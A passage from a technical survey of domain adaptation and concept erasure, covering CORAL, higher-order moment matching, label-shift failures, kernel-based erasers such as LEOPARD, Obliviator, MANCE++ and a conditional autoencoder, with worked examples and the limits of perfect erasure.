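*Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) introduced CORAL, short for correlation alignment. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe it in more detail. They assume that every feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in each domain. With $C_S$ and $C_T$ as the source and target covariance matrices, CORAL then applies

$$x \mapsto C_T^{1/2}\, C_S^{-1/2}\, x$$

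to the source examples. A classifier trained on the result works directly on unedited target examples.

This is whitening and recolouring, the member of the family $A_R$ with no rotation between the two steps. Like MiMiC, it gives the source the target's covariance, but it moves the points further than necessary unless the two covariance matrices commute. The extra distance can matter because each source point keeps its label, and a needless rotation could carry one class to where the target has another.

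In practice, CORAL doesn't match the covariances exactly. To keep the matrices invertible, Sun and colleagues add 1 to every diagonal entry before whitening and recolouring. If the matrices commute, a direction with source variance $s$ and target variance $t$ has variance $s(t+1)/(s+1)$ after the edit. For $s = 0.1$ and $t = 2$, that is 0.27 rather than the target's 2. Accuracy on the target hardly changed when they varied the added constant between 0 and 1, so improving the classifier apparently did not require an exact match.

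CORAL has also been useful outside image recognition. In speaker recognition, it outperformed a more complicated nonlinear transformation, according to *The CORAL+ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of PLDA* (2018).

Sun and Saenko turned the idea into a training objective in *Deep CORAL* (2016). Instead of editing finished features, they train the network to produce features whose covariances agree. In the notation of *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021), the penalty is

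$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\, \|C_S - C_T\|_F^2,$$

which is added, with some weight, to the classification loss on the source. The network could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking all its features. Halving them divides the penalty by 16 without making the domains any more alike, so the classification loss has to keep the features informative.

### Matching third and fourth moments

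Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *HoMM*, argued that covariances are too coarse for the non-Gaussian features of deep networks. Their penalty compares the averages of all products of $p$ coordinates:

$$\frac{1}{L^p}\left\| \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i} h_{S,i}^{\otimes p} - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i} h_{T,i}^{\otimes p} \right\|_F^2,$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $L$ is its length and $h^{\otimes p}$ lists the products. With $L = 128$, there are about 2 million entries at third order and 268 million at fourth. The researchers therefore either split the features into groups or compare a random sample of entries, and 1,000 entries were enough for competitive results.

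The table shows average accuracy on the target domain. The digit tasks transfer between collections such as house numbers and handwritten digits. Office-31 contains product, webcam and SLR camera photographs of 31 kinds of office object, and Office-Home has 65 categories in four visual styles.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | CORAL | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three tasks | 74.5% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
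| Office-31, six tasks | 75.0% | 78.0% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Office-Home, five tasks | 54.8% | 65.4% | 67.3% | 70.0% |

CORAL helped on all three benchmarks, and matching higher-order moments helped more, but only up to a point. On the transfer from product photographs to webcam images, accuracy rose from 74.4% at first order to 89.8% at fourth, then fell to 80.2% at tenth. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few examples to estimate high-order moments. Each training batch on Office-31 contained 70 images per domain for a layer with 180 units, which is too few to produce even an invertible covariance matrix.

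These results don't show how much matching higher moments adds once the means and covariances match. Each version of the penalty uses moments of a single order, so the third-order version replaces covariance matching instead of adding to it. The researchers also tuned the settings by grid search, possibly choosing different ones for each task, and took CORAL's Office-Home results from another paper.

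Gharib, Hartmann and Klami (2025) repeated the comparison in *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings*, using the same architecture for every method. They tested on Office-31, where they left out the easiest task and used the same settings for all the others, and on VisDA-2017, where a network trained on computer renderings of objects has to classify real images. Their own method is GeoAdapt-AIRD. Central moment discrepancy (CMD) compares the moments of each coordinate separately.

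| Method | Moments matched | Office-31 | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 71.2% | 34.5% |
| Deep CORAL | 2 | 73.6% | 70.0% |
| CMD | 1, 2 | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| CMD | 1, 2, 3 | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| HoMM | 1, 2 | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| HoMM | 1, 2, 3 | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| GeoAdapt-AIRD | 1, 2 | 78.9% | 74.8% |

On VisDA-2017, matching covariances alone doubled the accuracy. Adding third moments helped in three of four comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 3 points for both CMD and HoMM on Office-31 and by 10 points for CMD on VisDA-2017, but fell by about 1 point for HoMM on VisDA-2017. The best method uses only means and covariances and compares them with a distance suited to the geometry of covariance matrices. So how a method measures differences in the first two moments can matter as much as whether it includes the third.

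Matching extra moments can also make results worse. In an image denoising test on pictures of clothing, HoMM with two moments cut the reconstruction error from 0.159 to 0.076, but adding the third raised it back to 0.159. On one Office-31 task, the transfer from SLR to webcam photographs, Deep CORAL lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 86.7%.

Gharib and colleagues found that every method worked best with 32 to 128 features, far fewer than the network normally produces. Covariances are harder to estimate when there are more features, which was also a problem for MiMiC on wide language models.

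### When a few moments are enough

The theory of moment-based adaptation begins with the same negative result as the theory of erasure: distributions can share any finite set of moments and still be very different. Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, translate this into classification error. For source density $p$, target density $q$ and any fixed classifier, the largest possible gap between its source and target errors, over all ways of labelling the inputs, is

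$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|p - q\|_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\, dx.$$

If the source and target densities differ, low source error is a misleading guide to target error for some labelling. Matched moments can rule this out only if they also force the densities to be close.

Zellinger and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by assuming that both densities have nearly the highest entropy possible for their moments. For means and covariances on an unbounded space, the density with the highest entropy is the Gaussian, and the argument is short. Let $p$ and $q$ share a mean and covariance, let $g$ be the Gaussian that has them too, and suppose that the entropies of $p$ and $q$ fall short of that of $g$ by at most $\varepsilon$. This shortfall equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $g$, so Pinsker's inequality gives $\|p - g\|_1 \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, and likewise for $q$. Therefore

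$$\|p - q\|_1 \le 2\sqrt{2\varepsilon} = \sqrt{8\varepsilon}.$$

The same bound applies to erasure. For two equally common classes with matched means and covariances, no probe of any kind can be right more often than

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{8\varepsilon} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

An entropy shortfall of 0.02 from a Gaussian, measured with natural logarithms, limits every probe to 60% accuracy. This extends the result for Gaussian classes to nearly Gaussian ones, but only if the whole vector is nearly Gaussian. Shortfalls add up over independent coordinates, and at a total of 0.5 the bound reaches 100% and no longer restricts the probe. A uniform coordinate has a shortfall of 0.18, so three of them are enough to make the bound useless.

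When moments agree only approximately, further assumptions are needed to conclude that the distributions are similar. Zellinger and colleagues give the example of two bell curves with means of 0.50 and 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.001. Their first two moments differ by only about 0.01, yet the curves hardly overlap. In concept erasure, a tiny error in a class mean can therefore leave the class readable if the representations vary very little in the direction of the error.

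The full theorem also limits how sharply the densities can vary, to exclude such cases. Its constants are so large that, in an application with five moments for each of five features, the guarantee requires 6.3 billion examples per domain and multiplies the remaining CMD discrepancy by about 296 million. The theorem gives conditions under which matching a few moments can work, but it can't certify the networks in the benchmarks above.

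The bound on target error has one more term, the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Measuring this term requires target labels, and an edit that aligns the domains can increase it.

### Matched distributions with misaligned classes

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example where alignment is perfect but classification fails. The source is uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, with positive examples above −0.5. The target is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, with positive examples below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every example correctly in both domains.

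Adding 1 to every source example and subtracting 1 from every target example makes both domains uniform from 0 to 1, so no probe can tell them apart. But the source positives occupy the upper half of the interval and the target positives the lower half. Any classifier therefore classifies each point correctly in exactly one of the domains, so its error rates on the two domains add to 100%.

If we treat the domain as the concept and the two domains are equally large, mean matching or QLEACE would make this same shift, because the variances are already equal and the shift moves each domain's mean to the overall mean of 0.5. Higher moments don't cause the failure, and neither do label proportions, since half of the examples in each domain are positive.

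Different label proportions make misalignment unavoidable. Suppose the features have the same distribution in both domains. A classifier then labels the same share $r$ of examples positive in each. If the true shares are $p_S$ and $p_T$, it must be wrong about at least $|r - p_S|$ of the source examples and $|r - p_T|$ of the target examples, so the error rates satisfy

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |p_S - p_T|.$$

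Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that also covers features that are only partly aligned. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 1. Write $Y$ for the labels and $F$ for the features. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(F_S, F_T)\Big)^2.$$

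*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features while minimizing source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ between domains, because the minimum error rises as the features become more closely aligned.

### A threshold that moves from 0 to 0.9

Matching the mean and variance alone can cause the problem. Suppose a single feature is centred at 1 for positive examples and at −1 for negative ones, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, in both domains. If half of the source examples are positive, the best source threshold is 0. It misclassifies 0.04% of examples, and it would do equally well on the target whatever the target's label proportions.

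Let 95% of the target examples be positive. The source has mean 0 and variance $1 + 0.09 = 1.09$. The target has mean $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ and variance $0.19 + 0.09 = 0.28$. The map that gives the source the target's mean and variance is

$$x \mapsto 0.9 + \sqrt{0.28/1.09}\; x \approx 0.9 + 0.51x.$$

The source classes move to 1.41 and 0.39, and a classifier trained on them has its threshold halfway between them, at 0.9. More than a third of the target's positive examples fall below that value, and the target error rises to 35%.

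Nothing about the classes themselves had changed between the domains. The method treated a difference in label proportions as a difference in features. With several features, the same confusion affects the covariance matrix. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means and $p$ is the share of positives, the pooled covariance is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top,$$

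so it depends on $p$ even if every class looks the same in both domains.

Matching the whole distribution would be worse. In one dimension, the transport map sends each quantile of the source to the same quantile of the target. The threshold at 0 is the source median, so it moves to the target median, about 0.98. The classifier then labels half of the target positive, and its overall error on the target is 45%, the minimum that the simple bound allows.

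| Positive share in target | Error without matching | Error after matching mean and variance | Error after matching the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 0.04% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.04% | 7.3% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.04% | 23% | 40% |
| 95% | 0.04% | 35% | 45% |

Matching higher moments can therefore solve the problem of distributions that differ beyond their covariances, but make this one worse. CORAL may sometimes do well partly because it matches the distributions incompletely.

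One remedy is to match each class separately, which requires guessing the target labels. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A Class-aware Optimal Transport Approach with Higher-Order Moment Matching*, train a network to assign each target example to a source class and then match higher-order moments class by class. The guesses can reintroduce the problem, because one term in their objective encourages the network to spread target examples equally over the classes. If 95% of the target examples were positive, that term would favour labelling too many of them negative.

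### Gender within one profession

In concept removal, gender corresponds to the domain and profession to the class label. Matching the representations of men and women over all biographies has the same problem, because the mix of professions differs between the two groups.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses a version of Bias in Bios restricted to surgeons and nurses. In its training data, about 87% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons. Consider a hypothetical representation with one coordinate, centred at 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses with noise of 0.3, that does not depend on gender within either profession. The mean is then 0.74 for men and −0.79 for women. Mean matching moves every man down by 1.53, which puts male nurses at −2.53 while female nurses stay at −1. A probe given the profession can now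 identify gender more than 99% of the time, whereas before it could only predict gender from how common each gender is in that profession. MiMiC, which also narrows the men's spread by about 7%, has much the same effect.

A label-free eraser such as LEACE can leave existing leakage of this kind in place, though it can't create it. Pont and Garth measured how much remained. They reduced each representation to 128 coordinates, applied several erasers, and kept only results for which a linear probe on the pooled data had a balanced accuracy below 55%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each value of the concept, so chance is 50%.) They then trained a separate linear probe within each of the two task classes and used the true task label to choose between them.

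The other datasets were bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, tweets in two dialects, and online comments that may mention gender or sexual orientation. KRaM is a nonlinear eraser. Their leakage scores correspond to these balanced accuracies:

| Concept | Unedited, by task class | LEACE, by task class | KRaM, by task class | LEACE, pooled nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 92.9% | 86.2% | 72.3% | 87.3% |
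| Gender | 99.3% | 97.5% | 79.4% | 99.0% |
| Dialect | 80.9% | 69.1% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Identity mention | 75.9% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 68.0% |

After LEACE, a linear probe could barely predict gender across surgeons and nurses together, but within the two professions it was right 97.5% of the time. The means matched only in the pooled data. An auditor who checked only the pooled probe would have missed nearly all of the leakage. These datasets are hard tests because the concept and the task label agree in 88% to 95% of training examples. Pont and Garth did not test MiMiC or QLEACE.

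The argument about label proportions also applies to these biographies, where complete erasure would limit a classifier's accuracy. If the representations had the same distribution for men and women, a classifier would have to label the same share of each group as surgeons. In the test data, 87% of men and 10% of women are surgeons, so the classifier's error rates for the two groups would add up to at least 76 percentage points. With the numbers of men and women in the data, its overall accuracy could not exceed 69%.

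A classifier trained after LEACE predicted profession with 76.6% accuracy, down from 96.8% before the edit. That is still above the limit, so the edited representations must still differ by gender. KRaM removed more gender information, and accuracy fell to 68.2%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable when men and women are made indistinguishable in a dataset where gender and profession are so closely linked.

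Matching men and women within each profession would avoid moving male nurses away from female nurses. Erasure researchers often have both labels, so unlike in domain adaptation, they don't need to guess the profession. But the pooled groups would then differ again, because a representation that reveals someone's profession also helps predict their gender. The linear guardedness theorem by He and colleagues describes the same conflict. Matching by profession also requires many more covariance matrices. The full set of 28 occupations would need 56, each estimated from a fraction of the data.

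### A readable domain is not a failure

Domain adaptation differs from concept removal in what counts as success. Adaptation aims for accuracy on new data, which a classifier can achieve even when the domain is easy to identify. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the sign of the feature always identifies the domain before the shift, yet one rule classifies both domains perfectly. The feature therefore needs no editing unless the goal is to hide the domain. The shift does hide it, but then no classifier can be accurate in both domains.

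Accuracy on the target therefore doesn't measure leakage. Fourth-order matching raised average accuracy on Office-31 from CORAL's 78.0% to 85.5%, so the features had become more useful for recognizing office objects. But the camera or website that an image came from may still have been easy to identify. Checking this would require training a fresh probe to predict the domain, whereas Chen and colleagues compared the methods by their accuracy at recognizing objects.

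## Matching more moments or the whole distribution

An affine map has too few parameters to match third and fourth moments as well as means and covariances. HoMM matches these higher moments in domain adaptation, and doing the same here could remove what MiMiC and QLEACE leave behind. But in 768 dimensions an affine map has 590,592 parameters, and matching a mean and covariance uses up 296,064 of them. The other 294,528 describe the free rotation between whitening and recolouring. Each class has about 75.8 million distinct third-order moments, which gives about 257 equations for each remaining parameter, and 14.6 billion fourth-order moments.

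The obstacle is easier to see with one coordinate. Skewness is the third moment of a variable after rescaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. An affine map can only preserve skewness or flip its sign, so it can't make a lopsided class symmetric.

Nonlinear maps are more flexible, but they still require estimates of the moments. For a standard Gaussian coordinate, the sampling variance of the average of $x^4$ is 48 times that of the average of $x^2$. Heavy tails make estimation much harder. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment, so a larger sample does not help.

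### Different distributions with the same moments

Even a perfect match at every order can fail if the values have no upper limit. The standard example starts from a lognormal variable $e^U$, where $U$ is standard Gaussian. Let $p(x)$ be its density and give the two classes the densities

$$p(x)\,\big(1 + \sin(2\pi \ln x)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad p(x)\,\big(1 - \sin(2\pi \ln x)\big).$$

Their moments of order $n$ differ by

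$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{nU}\sin(2\pi U)\big] = 2e^{n^2/2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(2\pi(U + n))\big] = 2e^{n^2/2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(2\pi U)\big] = 0.$$

The first step holds because weighting a standard Gaussian by $e^{nu}$ moves its centre to $n$. Shifting a sine by a whole number of periods leaves it unchanged, and its average over a distribution symmetric about zero is zero.

These classes share every moment, so no polynomial probe of any degree beats a constant guess. But a classifier that checks whether the fractional part of $\ln x$ is below one half is right 82% of the time.

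This cannot happen if all values lie in a bounded region, such as the sphere that contains some models' normalized activations. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function there, so the full list of moments determines the distribution. But the list is infinite, so the methods below avoid matching moments one order at a time.

### One affine map per pair of clusters

If activations form several clusters, the affine formula can be applied locally. Abdullaev and colleagues model the source class as a mixture of Gaussians $N(a_k, \Sigma_k)$ with weights $p_k$, and the target class as another mixture. The cost of moving source cluster $k$ to target cluster $l$ is the squared distance between the two Gaussians. A small transport problem then gives $\gamma_{kl}$, the share of all probability that should go from $k$ to $l$. Each pair of clusters has its own map $T_{kl}$, given by the same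 formula as MiMiC, and a vector $x$ moves to

$$\hat T(x) = \sum_{k,l} P(k \mid x)\, \frac{\gamma_{kl}}{p_k}\, T_{kl}(x),$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from cluster $k$.

If the mixture model is correct, choosing one of the maps at random with these weights would reproduce the target distribution exactly. The formula instead averages the maps' outputs, which can give a worse match than MiMiC. In the earlier example, the source class is a standard Gaussian and the target class has two peaks at ±0.9, each with variance 0.19. The maps to the two peaks are $0.44x + 0.9$ and $0.44x - 0.9$, and their average is $0.44x$. The edited class therefore has a single peak and a variance of 0.19, while the target's variance is 1.

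In practice, Abdullaev and colleagues drop the covariances because they are too noisy to estimate for each cluster. Their method, CHaRS, finds clusters with k-means and shifts each vector by a weighted average of the differences between cluster centres, so it is mean matching with a shift that varies across the representation space. Giving each cluster its own variances, without correlations, did not improve the results.

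They compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, which learns an affine map from toxic to neutral activations. For Llama 3 8B, the toxicity rate measured by an automatic classifier was 4.8% without steering, 1.9% with Linear-AcT and 1.2% with CHaRS. CHaRS had a small loss of general ability relative to Linear-AcT, although the paper reports none. Perplexity on Wikipedia was higher with CHaRS for all three models (9.85 against 9.32 for Llama), and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was slightly lower. These tests assess the models' output, so they don't show what a newly trained probe could recover from the activations.

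### Measuring differences of every order at once

A kernel $k(x, y)$ measures how similar two vectors are. It equals the inner product of two longer vectors, $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$, whose entries are functions of the original coordinates and can be infinite in number. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average $\varphi$ of one class and that of the other. With $X_1, X_2$ drawn from one class and $Y_1, Y_2$ from the other,

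$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X_1, X_2) + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y_1, Y_2) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X_1, Y_1).$$

The choice of kernel determines what the MMD can detect. With $k(x, y) = x^\top y$, it is the distance between the class means. With $(x^\top y + 1)^2$, it also compares second moments, so MiMiC reduces it to zero. The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

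involves products of every order. It is a characteristic kernel, which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why difference-in-means steering must fail when two classes share a mean. The method then has no direction to follow, whatever else separates the classes. The paper's alternative moves each vector towards places where it is more similar, on average, to target vectors than to source vectors. It usually takes only one step, so it doesn't try to make the distributions equal.

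The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between a representation and a concept. It adds up the squared covariances between the features of one and the features of the other, and with characteristic kernels it is zero only if the two are independent. For a binary concept coded as two indicator variables, with a share $p$ in one class,

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

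so an edit that brings either measure to zero does the same to the other.

These statements are about exact distributions. In the example with three signs, the Gaussian kernel gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2/\sigma^2}\right)^3.$$

This is positive for every $\sigma$, but it falls quickly as the kernel gets wider, from 0.32 at $\sigma = 1$ to 0.000004 at $\sigma = 10$. If we add 765 coordinates of Gaussian noise and set $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared distance between vectors, a common choice, the squared MMD is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, while an estimate from 100,000 examples per class has a standard error of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. A training procedure that minimizes this estimate would detect no difference between the classes, although $x_1 x_2 x_3$ still identifies them without error. A narrower kernel responds to finer detail, but in 768 dimensions nearly all of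 its values are close to zero.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied linear erasure to the features $\varphi(x)$ instead of the original coordinates. They approximated the features with 1,024 numbers, then trained a projection that deletes one direction against a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the rest. Later steps need vectors in the original coordinates, so they also trained a network to produce vectors whose features resemble those left after erasure.

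They tested this on GloVe word vectors, where the concept was whether a word is associated with men or women. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel were more than 99% accurate. When the classifier used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, average accuracy fell to 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian ones and 75% for Laplace ones. Accuracy also fell to between 54% and 65% for classifiers with a linear kernel and to 49% for those with a sigmoid kernel, but most other classifiers were hardly affected. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with different settings was still 98% accurate. A network with a single hidden layer was 97% accurate whichever kernel the eraser had used, and combining several kernels in the eraser did not help.

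This doesn't contradict the theory of characteristic kernels. Deleting a direction can equalize the average features, but the edited features generally don't correspond to any vector in the original space. The network that maps them back can only approximate them, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its output. The edit preserved other information well. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396.

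### A learned projection

LEOPARD, the eraser of Saillenfest and Lemberger, avoids the mapping back by computing the MMD on the edited vectors themselves. It learns an orthogonal projection $P = UU^\top$ that keeps $r$ of the $d$ dimensions, by minimizing

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(PX \mid Z = 0,\; PX \mid Z = 1\big) + \gamma\,\|U^\top U - I\|_F^2.$$

The second term keeps the columns of $U$ close to perpendicular and close to unit length, and a final step replaces $UU^\top$ with the nearest exact projection. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels, with widths from one eighth of the typical distance between vectors to twice that distance.

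The projection is the same for both classes, so it cannot add information about the concept. It can also remove differences between the classes that MiMiC cannot. In the three-sign example, deleting any one of the three coordinates removes the class completely, along with anything else that coordinate encoded.

Training on the MMD alone left some linear signal, and the method worked better when LEACE was applied first. LEACE makes the class means equal, and they stay equal after a projection, so the combined method keeps LEACE's guarantee against linear probes.

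LEOPARD did less well on tweets. When it kept 15 dimensions, probes predicted dialect with 57.2% accuracy and sentiment with 70.2%. After erasure with KRaM, an older nonlinear method, the accuracies were 53.7% and 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a linear projection has to delete a large subspace when a network encodes the concept nonlinearly.

Their fairness results for biographies reveal leakage that the gender probe understates. If the edited vectors were independent of gender, any classifier trained on them would predict each occupation equally often for men and women. After LEACE and a projection to 50 dimensions, the differences between these shares, added up over the 28 occupations, still came to 0.29, compared with 0.57 for unedited vectors. Someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender with a balanced accuracy of

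$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 0.29 \approx 57\%.$$

The gender probe had scored 54.1%, within a point of always guessing the more common gender.

### Erasing in repeated rounds

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a nonlinear encoder. Training lowers the HSIC between the encoder's output and the concept while keeping the HSIC between the output and the original vectors high. If task labels are available, training can also preserve the output's dependence on them. The method then solves an eigenvalue problem to select the directions to keep, and repeats the procedure.

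Simai and colleagues object that HSIC is a poor measure of how much information survives. Multiplying all the outputs by the same number changes their HSIC with the original vectors but loses no information. Avitan and colleagues point out that the output can have a different number of coordinates from the input, in which case it cannot go back into the model.

Their own method, MANCE++, changes vectors in small steps and keeps their dimension. It starts with LEACE and the deletion of two covariance directions, then repeats a loop:

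1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at each vector.
2. Keep only the part of that direction that lies along the main directions of variation among the vector's nearest neighbours in the original data.
3. Reduce the vector's component along the result, moving it by at most a set fraction of the average distance to those neighbours.

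A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds. The restriction to neighbouring directions is meant to keep edited vectors similar to ones the model produces, so that other information survives.

Avitan and colleagues applied MANCE++ to the 39 combinations of language model and concept described earlier. They limited how far accuracy could fall on a second task, such as predicting occupation when the concept was gender. With a limit of three percentage points, 37 combinations had at least one edit that stayed within it, and in 32 of those, accuracy at predicting the concept (gender, sycophancy or safety) fell to chance. Leakage across the 37 averaged 0.1 points, compared with 8.9 after the two opening steps alone. Without the neighbour restriction, 6 to 10 points of leakage remained. Gender was the hardest concept to remove because it is linked to occupation. Accuracy at predicting gender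 fell to chance in 3 of 13 models when occupation accuracy could fall by one point, and in 12 of 13 when it could fall by five.

These figures are probably too favourable. For each combination, Avitan and colleagues report the round with the least leakage, apparently chosen on the same 2,400 test examples used to measure it. Accuracy on 2,400 examples has a standard error of about one point, and their threshold for counting a result as chance is half a point, so some rounds will qualify by luck. The probes also had only 7,200 training examples, far fewer than the order of $d^2$ that practical algorithms need in the model of Székely and colleagues. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed probe, with no guarantee.

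The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain. Obliviator reached chance in 13 to 17 combinations, but two tables differ on how often it stayed within the strictest limit on other losses. One counts only 13 combinations, and the other counts all 39.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues train two networks together. An encoder $e$ turns a representation $X$ into a code $X' = e(X)$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct $X$ from the code and the concept $Z$. The loss is

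$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - d(X', Z)\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(X', Z).$$

The first term penalizes lost information. The decoder receives the concept separately, so the encoder doesn't need to store it, and the second term penalizes any information about the concept in the code. The code is the erased representation and can be computed without a label.

Their main theorem describes what happens if training succeeds completely, so that the decoder reconstructs every $X$ exactly and the code is independent of the concept. The code is a function of $X$, so

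$$I(X; X') = I(X, Z; X') = I(Z; X') + I(X; X' \mid Z).$$

The first term on the right is zero by independence. The second equals $H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid X', Z)$, and the subtracted entropy is zero because the code and the concept together determine $X$. Therefore

$$I(X; X') = H(X \mid Z),$$

which is the most that any perfectly erased representation can keep, according to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

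The theory assumes that $X = f(U, Z)$, where $f$ never gives the same output for different inputs and $U$, everything that should be kept, is independent of the concept. This independence fails for gender and occupation. Simai and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulation where $U$ had three coordinates, and they varied how strongly the concept depended on the first. Probes for the concept stayed at chance at every level of dependence. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the first became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew.

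Even if an encoder keeps as much information as possible, a classifier may be unable to use it. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for gender and one for occupation, in data where 87% of men and 10% of women are surgeons and everyone else is a nurse. An encoder could replace the occupation coordinate with each person's rank among people of the same gender, from 0 for the most nurse-like to 1 for the most surgeon-like. Ranks are uniform for both genders, and rank plus gender recovers the original, so both conditions of the theorem hold. But a rank between 0.13 and 0.90 means a surgeon for a man and a nurse for a woman, which is the same misalignment that occurs in domain adaptation.

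For steering, Simai and colleagues rule out such mix-ups by also assuming that no rearrangement of the values of $U$ leaves its distribution unchanged. They call this assumption mild. It holds for a discrete $U$ whose values all have different probabilities, but never for a continuous $U$.

This table compares erasers on BERT vectors from Bias in Bios. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the values in the first four rows, and Simai and colleagues measured those in the last three, which are approximate.

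| Eraser | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | 56% | 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

At about the same gender accuracy, the autoencoder kept the most information about occupation, without using occupation labels. But the two groups used different probes, and Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method. Results also varied with the language model. For Llama 3.2 1B, gender accuracy fell only to about 63%, and occupation accuracy was 81%.

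The weight $\lambda$ and the length of training control the trade-off. After 200 passes through the data, probes predicted gender with 60.4% accuracy and occupation with 76.3%. After 500 passes, accuracy was 54.7% for gender and 72.3% for occupation.

Some dependence remained after training. The independence test found it in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000 erased tweets and in 4 of 20 samples of 2,000. If the codes were independent, the test would find dependence in about one sample in 20. Training reduced the HSIC at least 84-fold but not to zero, so this network did not reach the ideal that the theorem describes.

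The steering results probably come from a model that erased less than the one in the erasure experiment. Simai and colleagues decoded every biography with the same gender and trained a new occupation probe on the output. The probe scored 80.0% for BERT. With gender fixed, the decoded vectors depend only on the code, so the code must have supported at least that accuracy. The codes in the erasure experiment gave only about 74%. A different setting of $\lambda$ would explain the gap, and would mean that no single model achieved both results.

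### The price of full removal

When the concept and the task are related, perfect erasure has to damage the task. Write $Y$ for the task label. If $X'$ is independent of $Z$, then

$$I(X'; Y) \le I(X'; Y, Z) = I(X'; Z) + I(X'; Y \mid Z) \le H(Y \mid Z).$$

An erased representation can therefore hold no more information about the task label than the uncertainty that remains about the label once the concept is known. If the concept determines the label, the representation can hold none. For the surgeons and nurses above, with equally many men and women, occupation has an entropy of 1.00 bits, and 0.51 bits remain once gender is known. Any method that erased gender perfectly would destroy about half of the information about occupation.

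The link is weaker across all 28 occupations. On unedited vectors, the shares of men and women that Saillenfest and Lemberger's classifier assigned to each occupation differed by 0.57 in total. If the true shares differ by as much, a classifier that ignores gender must have error rates for men and women that add up to at least half of that, 0.285, which would limit its accuracy to about 87%. Accuracy was only 80% even on the unedited vectors, so this limit alone does not explain the drop to 74% on the autoencoder's codes, and part of that loss may be avoidable.

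*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also derives an eraser that leaves zero mutual information between the representations and the concept. It assumes that representations take finitely many values and that the user knows their distribution, which may be hard to estimate from little data, according to the paper. Continuous activation vectors almost never repeat, so a user would first have to replace each one with a vector from a finite set of typical vectors. This replacement also loses information, and the erased representations would be independent of the concept only to the extent that the estimated probabilities are correct.

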